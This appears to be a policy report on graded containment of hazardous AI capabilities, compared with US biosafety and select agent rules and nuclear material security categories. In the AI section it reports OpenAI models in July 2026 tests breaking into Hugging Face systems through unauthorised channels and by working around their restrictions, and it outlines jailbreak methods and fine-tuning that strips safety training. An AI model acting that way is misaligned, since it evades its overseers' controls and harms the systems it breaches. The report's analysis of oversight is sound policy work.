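# Graded containment of hazardous AI capabilities, and who should control it

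## What graded containment is and what it would contain in AI

Graded containment means matching the strictness of safeguards and access limits to how dangerous a thing is. Biological laboratories do this with numbered biosafety levels, and nuclear sites do it with categories of material. Nuclear regulators call it a "graded approach". The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Use of a Graded Approach in the Application of the Management System* (2014) uses the term for a structured method of fitting the stringency of control to the risk of losing control. The agency's 2022 glossary, quoted in a literature review by the Finnish research centre VTT, relates that risk to the likelihood and possible consequences of losing control, and calls for a match only "to the extent practicable".

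The definition in the US Department of Energy's (DOE's) *Graded Approach* lists the magnitude of the hazard as one factor among several, alongside a facility's mission, its particular characteristics and the stage it has reached in its life. Two sites that hold the same material can therefore end up with different controls.

AI developers took up graded containment in September 2023, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a policy with an ascending series of "AI Safety Levels" modelled loosely on the US biosafety levels. Version 1.0 tied each level to an ability a model might acquire. Other frontier developers, meaning companies that train models at or near the limit of current ability, have since written similar policies. Since April 2026, developers have released some of the strongest models only to vetted users.

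Any system of graded containment has to settle five things, whether it deals with microbes, metal or software:

1. Which tier the hazard belongs to. A hazard tier is one level in a ranking of dangers, with its own required safeguards. In AI the line between two tiers is usually a capability threshold, the stated ability at which a model moves into the higher one.
2. Which safeguards the tier requires. For an AI model, a safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from it, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, securing the computers that hold it or vetting the people who use it.
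3. Who may come in. At a laboratory this is a matter of doors and badges. For a model it is a matter of accounts, and trusted access is the arrangement in which vetted users get a model, or abilities of a model, that others do not.
4. Who checks that the tier is right and that the safeguards work.
5. Who can overrule the people in charge, for instance by moving a model to a stricter tier or halting its release.

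The power to check a decision is easy to confuse with the power to overrule it. An auditor who can report a fault but cannot stop a release has only the power to check.

A capability threshold is a stand-in for risk. The harm a model would do depends on who gets hold of it and what defences they meet, which nobody can observe in advance, but developers can at least test what the model is able to do.

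Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that the usual dispute over whether to publish a model or keep it behind a company's interface merges the decision about how capable a system may become with the decision about who may obtain a given capability. They propose three tiers of access instead. Anyone may use a deliberately limited model for learning, even anonymously. Researchers and businesses get stronger models on terms that tighten as capability rises, up to registration and proof of identity. Models at or near the frontier go only to vetted organisations, through interfaces that log each use and let the provider cut a user off. By contrast, most policies on biological uses of AI assume that access is either public or private and offer little guidance on verified researchers, according to *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of which biological requests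 models refuse.

### The file, the answers and the actions

There are three different things to contain in AI, and they call for different safeguards.

One is the model itself, which is a very large file of numbers called model weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights, which determine what output the model produces from a given input. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey written with guidance from over 100 experts, sets out seven degrees of access, from a model that no outsider can use to one whose weights, data and code are free for any use. The important change for containment comes at the fifth degree, where outsiders first get the file. Before that, they may be able to chat with the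 model, connect their own software to it or even adapt it to their needs, but the file stays with the developer.

A developer that keeps a model's weights can separately control which abilities users can call on, because it can refuse, record or limit the requests they send. These controls typically fail through jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, such as a forbidden request presented as fiction or split into harmless-looking parts. *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a November update in the same series, summarised tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Those tests predate the strongest models of 2026, so the rate may have changed. Because jailbreaks can succeed, developers use several layers of safeguards, from training through to monitoring after release, so that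 one failure does less damage.

Graded containment would also cover what a model does when it runs with tools. An AI agent is a system that can write files, use the web or delegate work to other agents with little or no human oversight, so a hazard can arise without a malicious user. Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* recounts that in July 2026, during OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. They did this by communicating through unauthorised channels and working around the restrictions on them. By late August, LawAI noted, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all announced serious failures to contain agents.

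Unlike a pathogen in a freezer, an AI model can act on its own, and it can do so before it is released. A rule that applies only when a product goes on sale would have missed the Hugging Face breach, which happened during internal use, meaning a developer's own running of a model before or without public release. Amos Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, likewise concludes that regulation has to include safeguards for risky internal uses as well as public releases. Toh and Jain treat autonomy as a reason in itself for a stricter tier. A model that works for long periods with delegated authority, or that can acquire resources and start further agents, moves towards their top tier even if its tested abilities alone would put it lower.

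The hazard a model poses also depends on the tools it can use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, warns that an agent joined to specialised biological software may have capabilities that are not apparent when evaluators examine either alone. A containment tier assigned to the model alone could therefore be too low for the combination.

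### Why a copied file differs from a vial or a kilogram of metal

If a thief takes a kilogram of enriched uranium, the owner has a kilogram less, and an inspector can find the gap with a scale and a ledger. A vial of virus is harder to keep count of because a thief who takes a drop can grow more, though this requires skill, equipment and living cells. Copying a model's weights requires storage and a network connection. The copy is exact and the original stays where it was, so an inventory won't reveal the theft.

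No one can recall copies of a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but that determined users can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. According to Toh and Jain, a developer loses the ability to monitor how people use each downloaded copy, limit the rate of use, revoke access, repair safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. Theft has the same effect as release, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025.

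Anyone with a copy of a model file can also alter it. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples, can undo the training that taught it to refuse. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that fine-tuning has also recovered access to hazardous information about pandemic agents. A safety test of the original model is therefore weak evidence of how altered copies will behave, and nobody has to test those copies before running them.

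Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering harmful material from its training data. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which this resisted such tampering ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards. But filtering is not a complete answer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that the makers of ESM3, a model of proteins, removed sequences relevant to biosafety from its training data, yet testers could still get it to reconstruct known hazardous proteins from fragments in a large fraction of attempts.

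A hosted AI model is in one respect easier to contain than a laboratory sample, because its developer keeps direct control of it while others use it. The developer keeps the weights on its own computers, gives users only the model's answers, and can cut off a customer or change a safeguard for everyone the same day. A laboratory loses direct control of a sample when it posts it to a colleague. In this respect, a model whose weights have been published is much harder to contain than a sample.

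Open weights also have benefits, which must be weighed against the case for any limit. Bengio and colleagues mention adaptation to neglected languages, outside scrutiny of models and processing sensitive data without sending it to a company. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* cites nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on the software platform GitHub in 2024, almost double the number of the year before. The case for releasing a weak model is strong, but release becomes a problem when a model has abilities that could do mass harm.

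### The capabilities at issue

Developers' policies concentrate on a short list of such abilities. The earliest version of Anthropic's policy named two broad dangers, deliberate misuse by people and destruction caused by a model acting on its own against its designer's intent. By October 2024, according to AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company had tied stricter safeguards to a model's ability to assist with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or to carry out AI research autonomously. Cyberattack is the other main capability of concern, and the restricted releases of 2026 have made it the most pressing.

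How much a model helps with biological and chemical weapons depends on its uplift, which is how much it improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other available help. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) ask whether novices with a language model do better than novices with only the internet. The Frontier Model Forum describes the usual design of an uplift study as a controlled trial in which one group has the model and the other has existing tools such as internet search. Suppose that 10 of 100 novices complete a task with search alone and 25 of another 100 complete it with a model. The uplift is 15 percentage points, and the success rate with the model is two and a half times the baseline.

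Measured uplift then depends on the baseline. Some developers' thresholds compare a model with the resources available in a fixed year, and others with those available now, as the Frontier Model Forum notes in a separate brief. Against a moving baseline, a new model that is barely better than last year's public one shows almost no uplift, even if both help far more than a library would. A series of such releases can greatly increase the danger even if no single release looks serious, a problem Bengio and colleagues raise for open-weight models in particular. In 2025, uncertainty about uplift led several companies to add safeguards to new models when their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons.

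The main difficulty with cyberattack is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or technology can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Suppose a model reads the code of a widely used mail server and finds a flaw that lets a stranger take over the machine. The programmer who maintains the server needs that finding to repair it, but a criminal could use it to break in. Both could make the same request and receive the same answer, and the request may not reveal what either will do next. In one example of defensive use, Google's Big Sleep, an agent that searches for unknown flaws, reportedly foiled attempts to exploit one in 2025.

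If a model refuses everyone, a security flaw stays open until somebody else finds it, but if it answers everyone, it also helps attackers. Biology has the same problem, which Jeff Dunn of the Digital Trust Council described at a panel covered in the Harvard Gazette's *Who's in charge here?* (2026): "You can't just put a knife through the middle and hope for the best." This dual use is the main reason to grade access by user as well as models by danger.

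Automated AI research differs from the other capabilities on the list because it has no obvious victim. The worry is that a model that helps build its successor could take a developer past several capability thresholds before the matching safeguards exist. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that automated AI research could accelerate AI progress rapidly and with little warning, while much of the best information about it stays inside the companies. Vetting customers would do little to reduce this hazard, since the developer can create it without any other users.

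### Who could decide

Someone has to place the model in a tier, admit the users and answer for mistakes. Under self-governance, the developer does all of this. It sets the tiers, applies the safeguards and judges its own compliance. Toh and Jain acknowledge that this is fast but object that it lacks independent verification.

Developers can also act jointly, for example through the Frontier Model Forum. On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* dismisses the commitment as self-regulation and calls for public licensing instead.

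Any further step brings in an external authority, a body outside the developer that can require, check or overrule its decisions. It might be a private auditor, who reviews whether a company meets a stated standard. On the Harvard panel, Dunn called evaluations that nobody has validated or audited "a marketing stunt". Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face worried about the opposite error, in which only about twenty approved organisations could evaluate models. He wanted the public to be able to report faults, perhaps with a promise that a company would not be liable if it fixed a reported fault within 60 days.

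National governments can make rules and enforce them. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Toh and Jain regard such thresholds as authoritative but slow and coarse. Governments can also intervene case by case. In spring 2026 the White House reportedly asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, one of its restricted models (Transformer, *Government control of AI has begun*). Some developers want government to play a larger role. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) analyses an OpenAI proposal to strengthen the US government's centre for AI standards and testing.

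The last candidate is an international body. Toh and Jain prefer that independent evaluators assign tiers, rather than developers or legislators. They would leave the work within each country to its AI safety institute and add an international standards organisation modelled on the IETF, which publishes the technical rules of the internet. This organisation would state the criteria for each tier and the evidence a developer must supply, but it would not by itself have the power to enforce them.

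These authorities can share the work. A developer might place its own model in a tier, an auditor might check the placement, and a government might keep the power to halt a release. In *Locked Down* (2026), Leicht expects the US government to take more control of frontier AI whatever critics prefer, and fears that the technology will end up with intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees. He proposes dividing control among agencies, the legislature and third parties while the arrangement can still change.

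## How biological laboratories grade and guard pathogens

The United States divides authority over dangerous microbes among scientists, their institutions, a research funder and federal agencies. The controls are in three sets of documents, which differ in how binding they are. *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* is a manual of good practice from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its editors call it advisory but recognise that some people use it as a regulation. The NIH Guidelines cover research with altered or synthetic genetic material, and institutions must follow them as a condition of research funding. The select agent rules are federal law and apply to anyone who holds a microbe or toxin on the government's list.

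Biosafety protects people from accidents with microbes, and biosecurity protects microbes from theft and misuse. A measure that serves one may do nothing for the other. A fan that draws air into the laboratory helps keep an escaped virus inside but won't stop a technician from stealing a vial. The two aims can also conflict, since a label that helps firefighters identify a freezer's contents also helps a thief find them. ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals, notes in its *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* that institutions should balance the two aims under the current manual, which also clarifies its advice on vetting staff.

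### From risk group to biosafety level

Biologists use the word "agent" for a microbe or toxin that can cause harm, which has nothing to do with AI agents. In the current Guidelines, NIH (2024) sorts agents into four risk groups by what they do to a healthy adult:

- Risk Group 1 agents have no association with disease.
- Risk Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious, and prevention or treatment is often available.
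- Risk Group 3 agents cause serious or lethal disease, for which prevention or treatment may be available.
- Risk Group 4 agents are likely to cause serious or lethal disease, and there is usually no prevention or treatment.

A biosafety level describes the laboratory and the way people work in it. There are four biosafety levels and four risk groups, so the two are easy to confuse. In a draft of the fourth edition of its laboratory manual, the World Health Organization (WHO) says that earlier editions led readers to think an agent's risk group directly determines the laboratory's level. The actual risk also depends on the procedure and on the competence of the people carrying it out.

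Each level keeps the precautions of the level below and adds more. Much of the extra protection depends on the biosafety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that filters the air and keeps droplets away from the worker. The examples here come from *Summary of biosafety level*, an overview by the teaching company Labster.

| Biosafety level | Example | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Bacillus subtilis*, a common soil bacterium | Basic hygiene and routine disinfection, with work on an open bench |
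| 2 | Measles virus | Training with pathogens, limits on entry during work, and a cabinet for steps that could put droplets into the air |
| 3 | The tuberculosis bacterium | A cabinet for all open work, respiratory protection where needed, double doors and air that flows inward |
| 4 | Ebola virus | An isolated zone or building, sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, and a shower on the way out |

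The principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project, makes the first risk assessment. The investigator starts from the agent's risk group, then considers how the agent spreads, how small a dose can infect, how much of it the experiment needs and whether a vaccine exists. Under the CDC manual, the laboratory next chooses a containment level, consults a specialist, checks that its staff can do the work safely and keeps the assessment under review. NIH calls risk assessment "ultimately a subjective process", so two competent people may reach different answers.

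The recommended biosafety level for the same microbe can change with the work being done. NIH places *Bacillus anthracis*, the bacterium that causes anthrax, in Risk Group 2. BMBL's *Agent Summary Statements* recommend Biosafety Level 2 when a laboratory first tries to grow bacteria from a patient's sample, and Level 3 as soon as staff suspect anthrax. They also recommend Level 3 for large or concentrated cultures, suspicious powders and work likely to put spores into the air. For studies of infected laboratory rodents, the animal version of Level 2 is enough.

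The difference is mainly due to how people become infected. According to BMBL, untreated anthrax kills about 20% of people infected through the skin and at least 80% of those who inhale it. A procedure that makes spores airborne therefore turns a moderate hazard into a severe one. Labster lists the bacterium under Level 3 without qualification, the shortcut WHO warns against.

Altering a microbe can also change its containment level. NIH tells laboratories to consider stricter containment for any strain more hazardous than its parent, and allows a lower level for some strains that have irreversibly lost the traits that made them dangerous. For an organism built from several sources, which may have no obvious parent, NIH suggests starting from the highest risk group among the sources and assuming that every genetic sequence will work as it did in its original host. This may still underestimate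 the risk, because sequences can be more dangerous together than any of them was alone.

The authorities also reclassify pathogens. In 2024 NIH moved West Nile virus and St. Louis encephalitis virus to Risk Group 2 to match the containment advice in the CDC manual, according to UMBC's *2024 Changes to the NIH Guidelines* (2024), a summary for the university's researchers. The manual can become outdated too. Its sixth edition, from 2020, describes three species of *Brucella* bacteria as select agents, but by August 2026 they were no longer on the lists of agents dangerous to people.

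### From Asilomar to the NIH Guidelines

The NIH Guidelines grew out of scientists' voluntary restraint. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The group worried, for example, that bacteria carrying new genes for toxins or drug resistance might escape and spread. It could not enforce the moratorium, but researchers largely kept to it.

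In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the moratorium. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the containment for each experiment matched its estimated risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should be postponed. They also recommended using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory, so that a leak would do less harm.

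NIH turned the Asilomar recommendations into its first Guidelines in 1976. NIH (2025) described that version as the framework for much of today's research when it announced an overhaul of the Guidelines. A scientist who broke the Guidelines could lose a grant, whereas the penalty for breaking the earlier moratorium was the disapproval of colleagues.

Day-to-day control belongs to the institution. NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* requires each organisation that does such research to have a standing Institutional Biosafety Committee, which reviews the procedures, people and facilities. The committee must have at least five members, including two with no other tie to the institution. Missouri S&T's *NIH Guidelines*, a university guidance page, still makes principal investigators, the scientists who lead the research, ultimately responsible for their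 laboratories' compliance.

More dangerous experiments need more approvals. NIH exempts some work altogether and lets other work begin as soon as the scientist notifies their institution's committee. Riskier experiments, including most of those with agents from Risk Groups 2 to 4, need the committee's approval before they start. Cloning the genes for the most potent toxins also requires approval from NIH's Office of Science Policy. A small class of "major actions" needs approval from both the committee and the NIH director. An institution can therefore block an experiment, but it cannot authorise the most dangerous kinds alone.

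Outsiders can now see more of the committees' work. NIH has published the names of committee members since 1 June 2025, according to the *Washington Update* from FASEB, a federation of biology societies. Institutions must also post the minutes of meetings held since that date.

#### Where privately funded work escapes

If an institution receives any NIH support for research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, all such research there must follow the Guidelines, whoever funds it. If the institution breaks them, NIH can suspend or end the funding it provides for this research, or require advance approval of every such project.

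A company that takes no NIH money for such research is outside this system. It may comply voluntarily, and the Guidelines protect its trade secrets if it does. The select agent rules still apply to it, but they cover only listed agents. A privately funded firm could genetically modify West Nile virus, which is not on the list, without approval under either system, although workplace-safety law and local rules might still apply. If this arrangement were copied in AI, a research funder would have little hold over frontier developers, because they raise most of their money privately.

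The US government has begun to revise these rules. An executive order of May 2025 called for a pause in federally funded research that makes pathogens dangerously more infectious or deadly, and for a strategy to govern such research done without federal money. NIH began its own overhaul in September 2025 and released a draft policy to replace the Guidelines on 19 August 2026.

NIH's *Request for Comment* says the draft would extend the Guidelines to all biohazards, reduce paperwork for low-risk research and strengthen the biosafety committees. The draft would also introduce risk-based review categories and new requirements for reporting incidents, according to CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance. None of this is binding yet. NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) schedules the final policy for autumn 2026, and NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* says the draft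 is open for comment until 19 October. Covering more hazards would not in itself give NIH power over laboratories it doesn't fund.

### Who may hold a listed agent

Before 2002, federal rules required laboratories to register if they shipped certain dangerous agents, but not if they only kept them. Congress closed this gap with a bioterrorism law passed after the anthrax letters of 2001. Regulators issued an interim rule in December 2002 that introduced registration and security checks. In November 2003 they amended it so that laboratories and staff could get provisional approval before their checks were complete, and they issued the final rule in March 2005 (Federal Register, 2005).

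eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, the government's online text of the rules as of August 2026, has 44 entries for agents that threaten people, eight of which also threaten animals. They include the Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium, ricin and reconstructed forms of the 1918 influenza virus. CDC runs the programme for human health, and the Department of Agriculture shares authority over the eight. The rules also cover DNA or RNA that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. They regulate the physical molecule, however, and not its sequence written down as text.

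The rules exempt some materials because they are less dangerous. Small amounts of certain toxins are exempt, with lower limits for more potent toxins. The limit for botulinum neurotoxin is a thousandth of the limit for ricin. A laboratory can also apply to have a weakened strain excluded, but the rules apply again if anyone restores the strain's virulence.

A laboratory that wants to work with a listed agent needs several approvals:

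1. The institution registers with the government. Its certificate covers one location, named agents and named activities, and lasts at most three years.
2. It appoints a Responsible Official, who must be physically present at the site, ensure compliance and arrange yearly internal inspections.
3. Each person who will have access goes through a security risk assessment by the Attorney General, which in practice the FBI carries out. The health or agriculture department then decides whether to approve the person, again for at most three years.
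4. Before the agent moves to another institution, regulators must authorise the transfer, and the recipient must already have a registration that covers it.

Under the rules, anyone able to gain possession of an agent has access to it, even if they never touch it. A cleaner who could open the freezer therefore needs either personal approval or a continuous escort. The law bars certain categories of people outright. Officials may also refuse anyone whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of acting for a foreign power.

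The rules allow some flexibility for urgent and routine medical work. A hospital laboratory that finds a listed agent in a patient's sample doesn't have to register if it secures the agent, reports it and normally destroys or transfers it within seven days. The health secretary can also exempt a laboratory for 30 days during a public health emergency, and can extend the exemption once.

#### Stricter rules for Tier 1

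In 2012 the government created a stricter category called Tier 1. The Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) defines it as the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or devastating effects on the economy, infrastructure or public confidence. The same microbe can rank very differently for biosafety and biosecurity. The anthrax bacterium, for example, is in Tier 1 but only in Risk Group 2. It does not normally spread from person to person and antibiotics can treat the infection, but its spores are hardy and easy to send through the post.

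Someone who passes an FBI check of their past can still become dangerous later. For Tier 1 agents, the eCFR therefore also requires the institution to assess the suitability of its staff and then monitor them continuously. Staff must report any incident or condition that could make their own or a colleague's access unsafe, and they receive yearly briefings on insider threats. The laboratory needs at least three security barriers and an intrusion alarm. Guards or police must be able to reach it within 15 minutes, unless the barriers can delay an intruder until they arrive.

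The rules for smallpox are even tighter. Anyone who works with the virus unescorted needs a Top Secret clearance, and the site must have a fourth barrier and guards on duty at all times.

Government inspectors may arrive without notice and copy any relevant records. Laboratories must report a theft or loss immediately, even if they have already recovered the material. The health department can suspend or revoke a laboratory's registration, and the laboratory must then stop all work with the agent at once. The department's inspector general can impose fines, and possessing a listed agent without registration can be a crime. An institution that loses its registration has 30 days to appeal, and a person who loses access has 180 days.

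A person therefore needs both the government's clearance and the institution's permission to gain access.

### Four failures and how they came to light

Laboratories have had serious failures under rules like these. In none of the four cases below did a routine inspection find the problem first.

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. BMBL records 22 cases, 11 of them from inhalation, and five deaths. The attack was discovered when doctors diagnosed the victims. In 2010 the FBI and the Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had acted alone. He had died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. A National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence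 alone could not establish where the spores came from.

If the FBI is right, the safeguards against insiders failed. Ivins had legitimate access and the skill to use it, so doors and airflow controls could not have stopped him. An expert panel that later reviewed his psychiatric records concluded that his history should have kept him from working with anthrax. Tier 1 suitability checks address this kind of threat, but they depend on colleagues being willing to report one another.

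On 3 August 2007, British officials confirmed foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious illness of livestock, in cattle near Pirbright in Surrey. A publicly funded research institute and a vaccine manufacturer, Merial, shared a site nearby, and both worked with the strain that had infected the animals. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, concluded that the virus had probably escaped from leaking drains between the laboratories and a waste treatment plant, and that construction vehicles had then probably carried contaminated soil off the site. The outbreak reached eight farms.

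Sick cattle revealed the leak, but the parties at the site already knew the drains were in poor condition and had disagreed over who should maintain them. The agriculture ministry licensed and inspected the laboratories and was also a major customer of the institute. A government review recommended transferring inspections to the Health and Safety Executive, so that the regulator would no longer also be a customer.

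In June 2014, a high-containment CDC laboratory in Atlanta prepared anthrax samples for colleagues testing a faster way to identify bacteria. Staff treated the samples to kill the bacteria, saw no growth after 24 hours and sent the samples to laboratories with less protection. About a week later, staff found bacteria growing on the plates they had used to check for growth. CDC initially estimated that about 75 employees might have been exposed, but none fell ill.

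The procedure for moving material to a lower biosafety level had failed because nobody had shown that the treatment reliably killed anthrax spores. CDC's own staff discovered the mistake. CDC helps to enforce the select agent rules, so inspectors from the Department of Agriculture, which shares responsibility for the programme, examined its laboratories.

In May 2015 a private company in Maryland grew live anthrax from a sample that the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had shipped as dead. The company discovered the problem before the Army or its regulators did, and told CDC. By July a Defense Department review had found that 86 laboratories in the United States and seven other countries had received live spores over a period of years. Dugway had irradiated the spores to kill them, but some survived and its tests failed to detect them.

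In January 2017 the US government tightened the rules on material that laboratories claim to have made harmless. Under the current regulations (eCFR), a laboratory must have data showing that its method works and must test the material for surviving pathogens. A certificate signed by the principal investigator must accompany each transfer. If a sample is found to contain live pathogens after it has left the laboratory, the Responsible Official must notify the government immediately.

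## How nuclear sites grade material and share authority with a regulator

A nuclear site can calculate its security category from the material it holds, whereas a biosafety level depends on someone's judgement of the microbe and the work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants and materials, divides plutonium and enriched uranium into three categories by their potential for use in weapons. According to the NRC's *Categories of special nuclear material*, Category I has the strictest requirements because it poses the greatest risk.

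### A tier set by arithmetic

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, which can. US rules call three materials "strategic": plutonium, uranium-233, and the uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 20%. Under eCFR's *Physical Protection of Plants and Materials* (2026), a site reaches Category I when it has a "formula quantity" of these materials, which means 5,000 grams or more by this sum:

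grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

Plutonium and uranium-233 count for more because a bomb needs less of them.

Suppose a site has 1,500 grams of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 1,200 grams of plutonium. The NRC formula counts each gram of plutonium as 2.5 grams, so the plutonium counts as 3,000 grams, the total is 4,500, and the site is in Category II. Another 200 grams of plutonium would raise the total to 5,000 and move the site into Category I. For a site with only one of these materials, the NRC sets the Category I threshold at 2 kilograms of plutonium or 5 kilograms of uranium-235. This site has less than either amount, but the formula adds the two materials together, so the site can't stay in the lower category by holding some of each.

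Category II starts above 1,000 grams of highly enriched uranium-235 or 500 grams of plutonium, and Category III starts above 15 grams of either. Less enriched uranium has higher thresholds.

An outsider can easily check a tier like this, but the cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. Uranium enriched to 19.9% never counts towards a formula quantity, so even several tonnes of it stay in Category II. In *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium*, Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argued that a tonne or less of uranium just under the 20% limit could be enough for a bomb. Several new reactor designs would use such fuel. AI rules based on the amount of computation used in training are also easy to check, but computation is a much less reliable measure of danger than grams of plutonium.

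The rules also cover material that an owner has split up. The NRC counts material on neighbouring sites together if the sites are close enough. It can also delay a shipment when two or more Category II loads in transit at the same time might add up to a formula quantity. The rules are more lenient within a site, where a company with a Category II amount spread over several buildings may use Category III security for any building that holds no more than a Category III amount.

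Some material is exempt from the strictest rules because it is too dangerous to steal. The exemption applies if the strategic material is hard to separate from other radioactive material and the mixture gives off more than 1 gray of radiation per hour at one metre. About five hours of exposure at that level would probably kill a person. Spent reactor fuel often qualifies, but it becomes less radioactive with age, so it can lose the exemption even if the amount of material stays the same.

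### What changes at 5,000 grams

The extra 200 grams of plutonium in the example would move the site from Category II to Category I, which requires much stronger security. eCFR's *Licensee fixed site and in-transit requirements for the physical protection* (2026) covers Category II, and eCFR's *Fixed site physical protection systems, subsystems, components, and procedures* (2026) covers Category I.

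| | Category II | Category I |
|---|---|---|
| Barriers | A lit area with controlled access and an intrusion alarm or similar monitoring | At least three physical barriers between the outside and the material |
| Guards | At least one watchman per shift | An armed response team of at least five, plus other guards |
| Entry | Screened staff who need access for their work, and escorted visitors | At least two people together, through a checkpoint with two armed guards |
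| Exit | Random searches of vehicles and packages | Normally two searches of each person, and a search of every vehicle and package |

The NRC requires Category I sites to prepare for well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or die, carry automatic weapons, and have help from an insider. The attackers might also use vehicle bombs or a cyberattack. Each shift of guards holds an exercise at least every four months, and a third of the exercises are mock attacks. The NRC watches one mock attack a year. The company employs the guards or hires a contractor, but either way it answers to the NRC for their performance. It must not warn its staff that an NRC security inspector has arrived.

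#### Material accounting and the two-person rule

Guards may miss a worker who takes a few grams at a time, so sites also keep accounts of their material. eCFR's *Formula Quantities of Strategic Special Nuclear Material* (2026) requires a physical inventory at least every six months. Staff measure the material and compare it with the records. The gap, called the inventory difference, is rarely zero, because measurements are imprecise and some material sticks to pipes and equipment.

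The company therefore estimates the standard error of the inventory difference, which is the typical gap that measurement error alone would produce. It must investigate any difference that is both more than three times the standard error and more than 200 grams of plutonium, or 300 grams of highly enriched uranium-235. If the standard error is 150 grams, a gap of 400 grams of plutonium would not trigger this requirement, because it is less than three times the standard error, or 450 grams. A government inventory at a fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, in 1965 left more than 90 kilograms of highly enriched uranium unexplained. Investigators still disagree about whether someone stole it or the plant lost it in processing.

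A theft could go unnoticed for the six months between inventories, so companies also test for losses during that time. For the material that is easiest to use in a bomb, the test must have at least a 95% chance of detecting, within three working days, the sudden loss of a formula quantity from processing. If the estimated loss exceeds a formula quantity, the plant must notify the NRC within 24 hours and must normally stop the affected processing until it has resolved the alarm.

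The two-person rule guards against insiders. At least two people must be present whenever anyone enters an area that contains strategic material, so that no one can take any unobserved. Packing a shipment, certifying its contents and repairing security equipment also require two people.

A second person offers little protection if they are involved in the theft, so the people who search outgoing rubbish and tools must not have access to the area. The accounting staff must be independent of production, and the accounts must be able to reveal false records even if an accountant colludes with someone who has authority over both the accounts and physical security.

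### Why Congress split the regulator from the promoter

From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety. It also made nuclear weapons. Critics argued that the commission could not judge an industry impartially while promoting it. The conflict became obvious in public hearings in 1972 and 1973 on emergency cooling systems, which are designed to keep a reactor's core from melting if it loses its normal coolant. The commission's leaders had played down doubts about these systems, and some of its own researchers disclosed those doubts at the hearings.

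In the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, Congress abolished the commission. The NRC took over regulation in January 1975, while a separate agency took over weapons and energy research. The new Department of Energy (DOE) absorbed that agency's functions in 1977. Congress split up the commission partly for safety and partly because the oil crisis had made politicians want an agency that would develop all kinds of energy.

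The split left DOE in charge of its weapons sites. According to the eCFR, the department is subject to NRC licensing only for the facilities that Congress specified. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at DOE's Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached the building where it stores highly enriched uranium. Some of the security cameras were broken, and the guards were slow to respond.

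### Self-policing after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood the problem and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made a similar mistake 18 months earlier, when the same type of valve stuck open there, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the staff at Three Mile Island.

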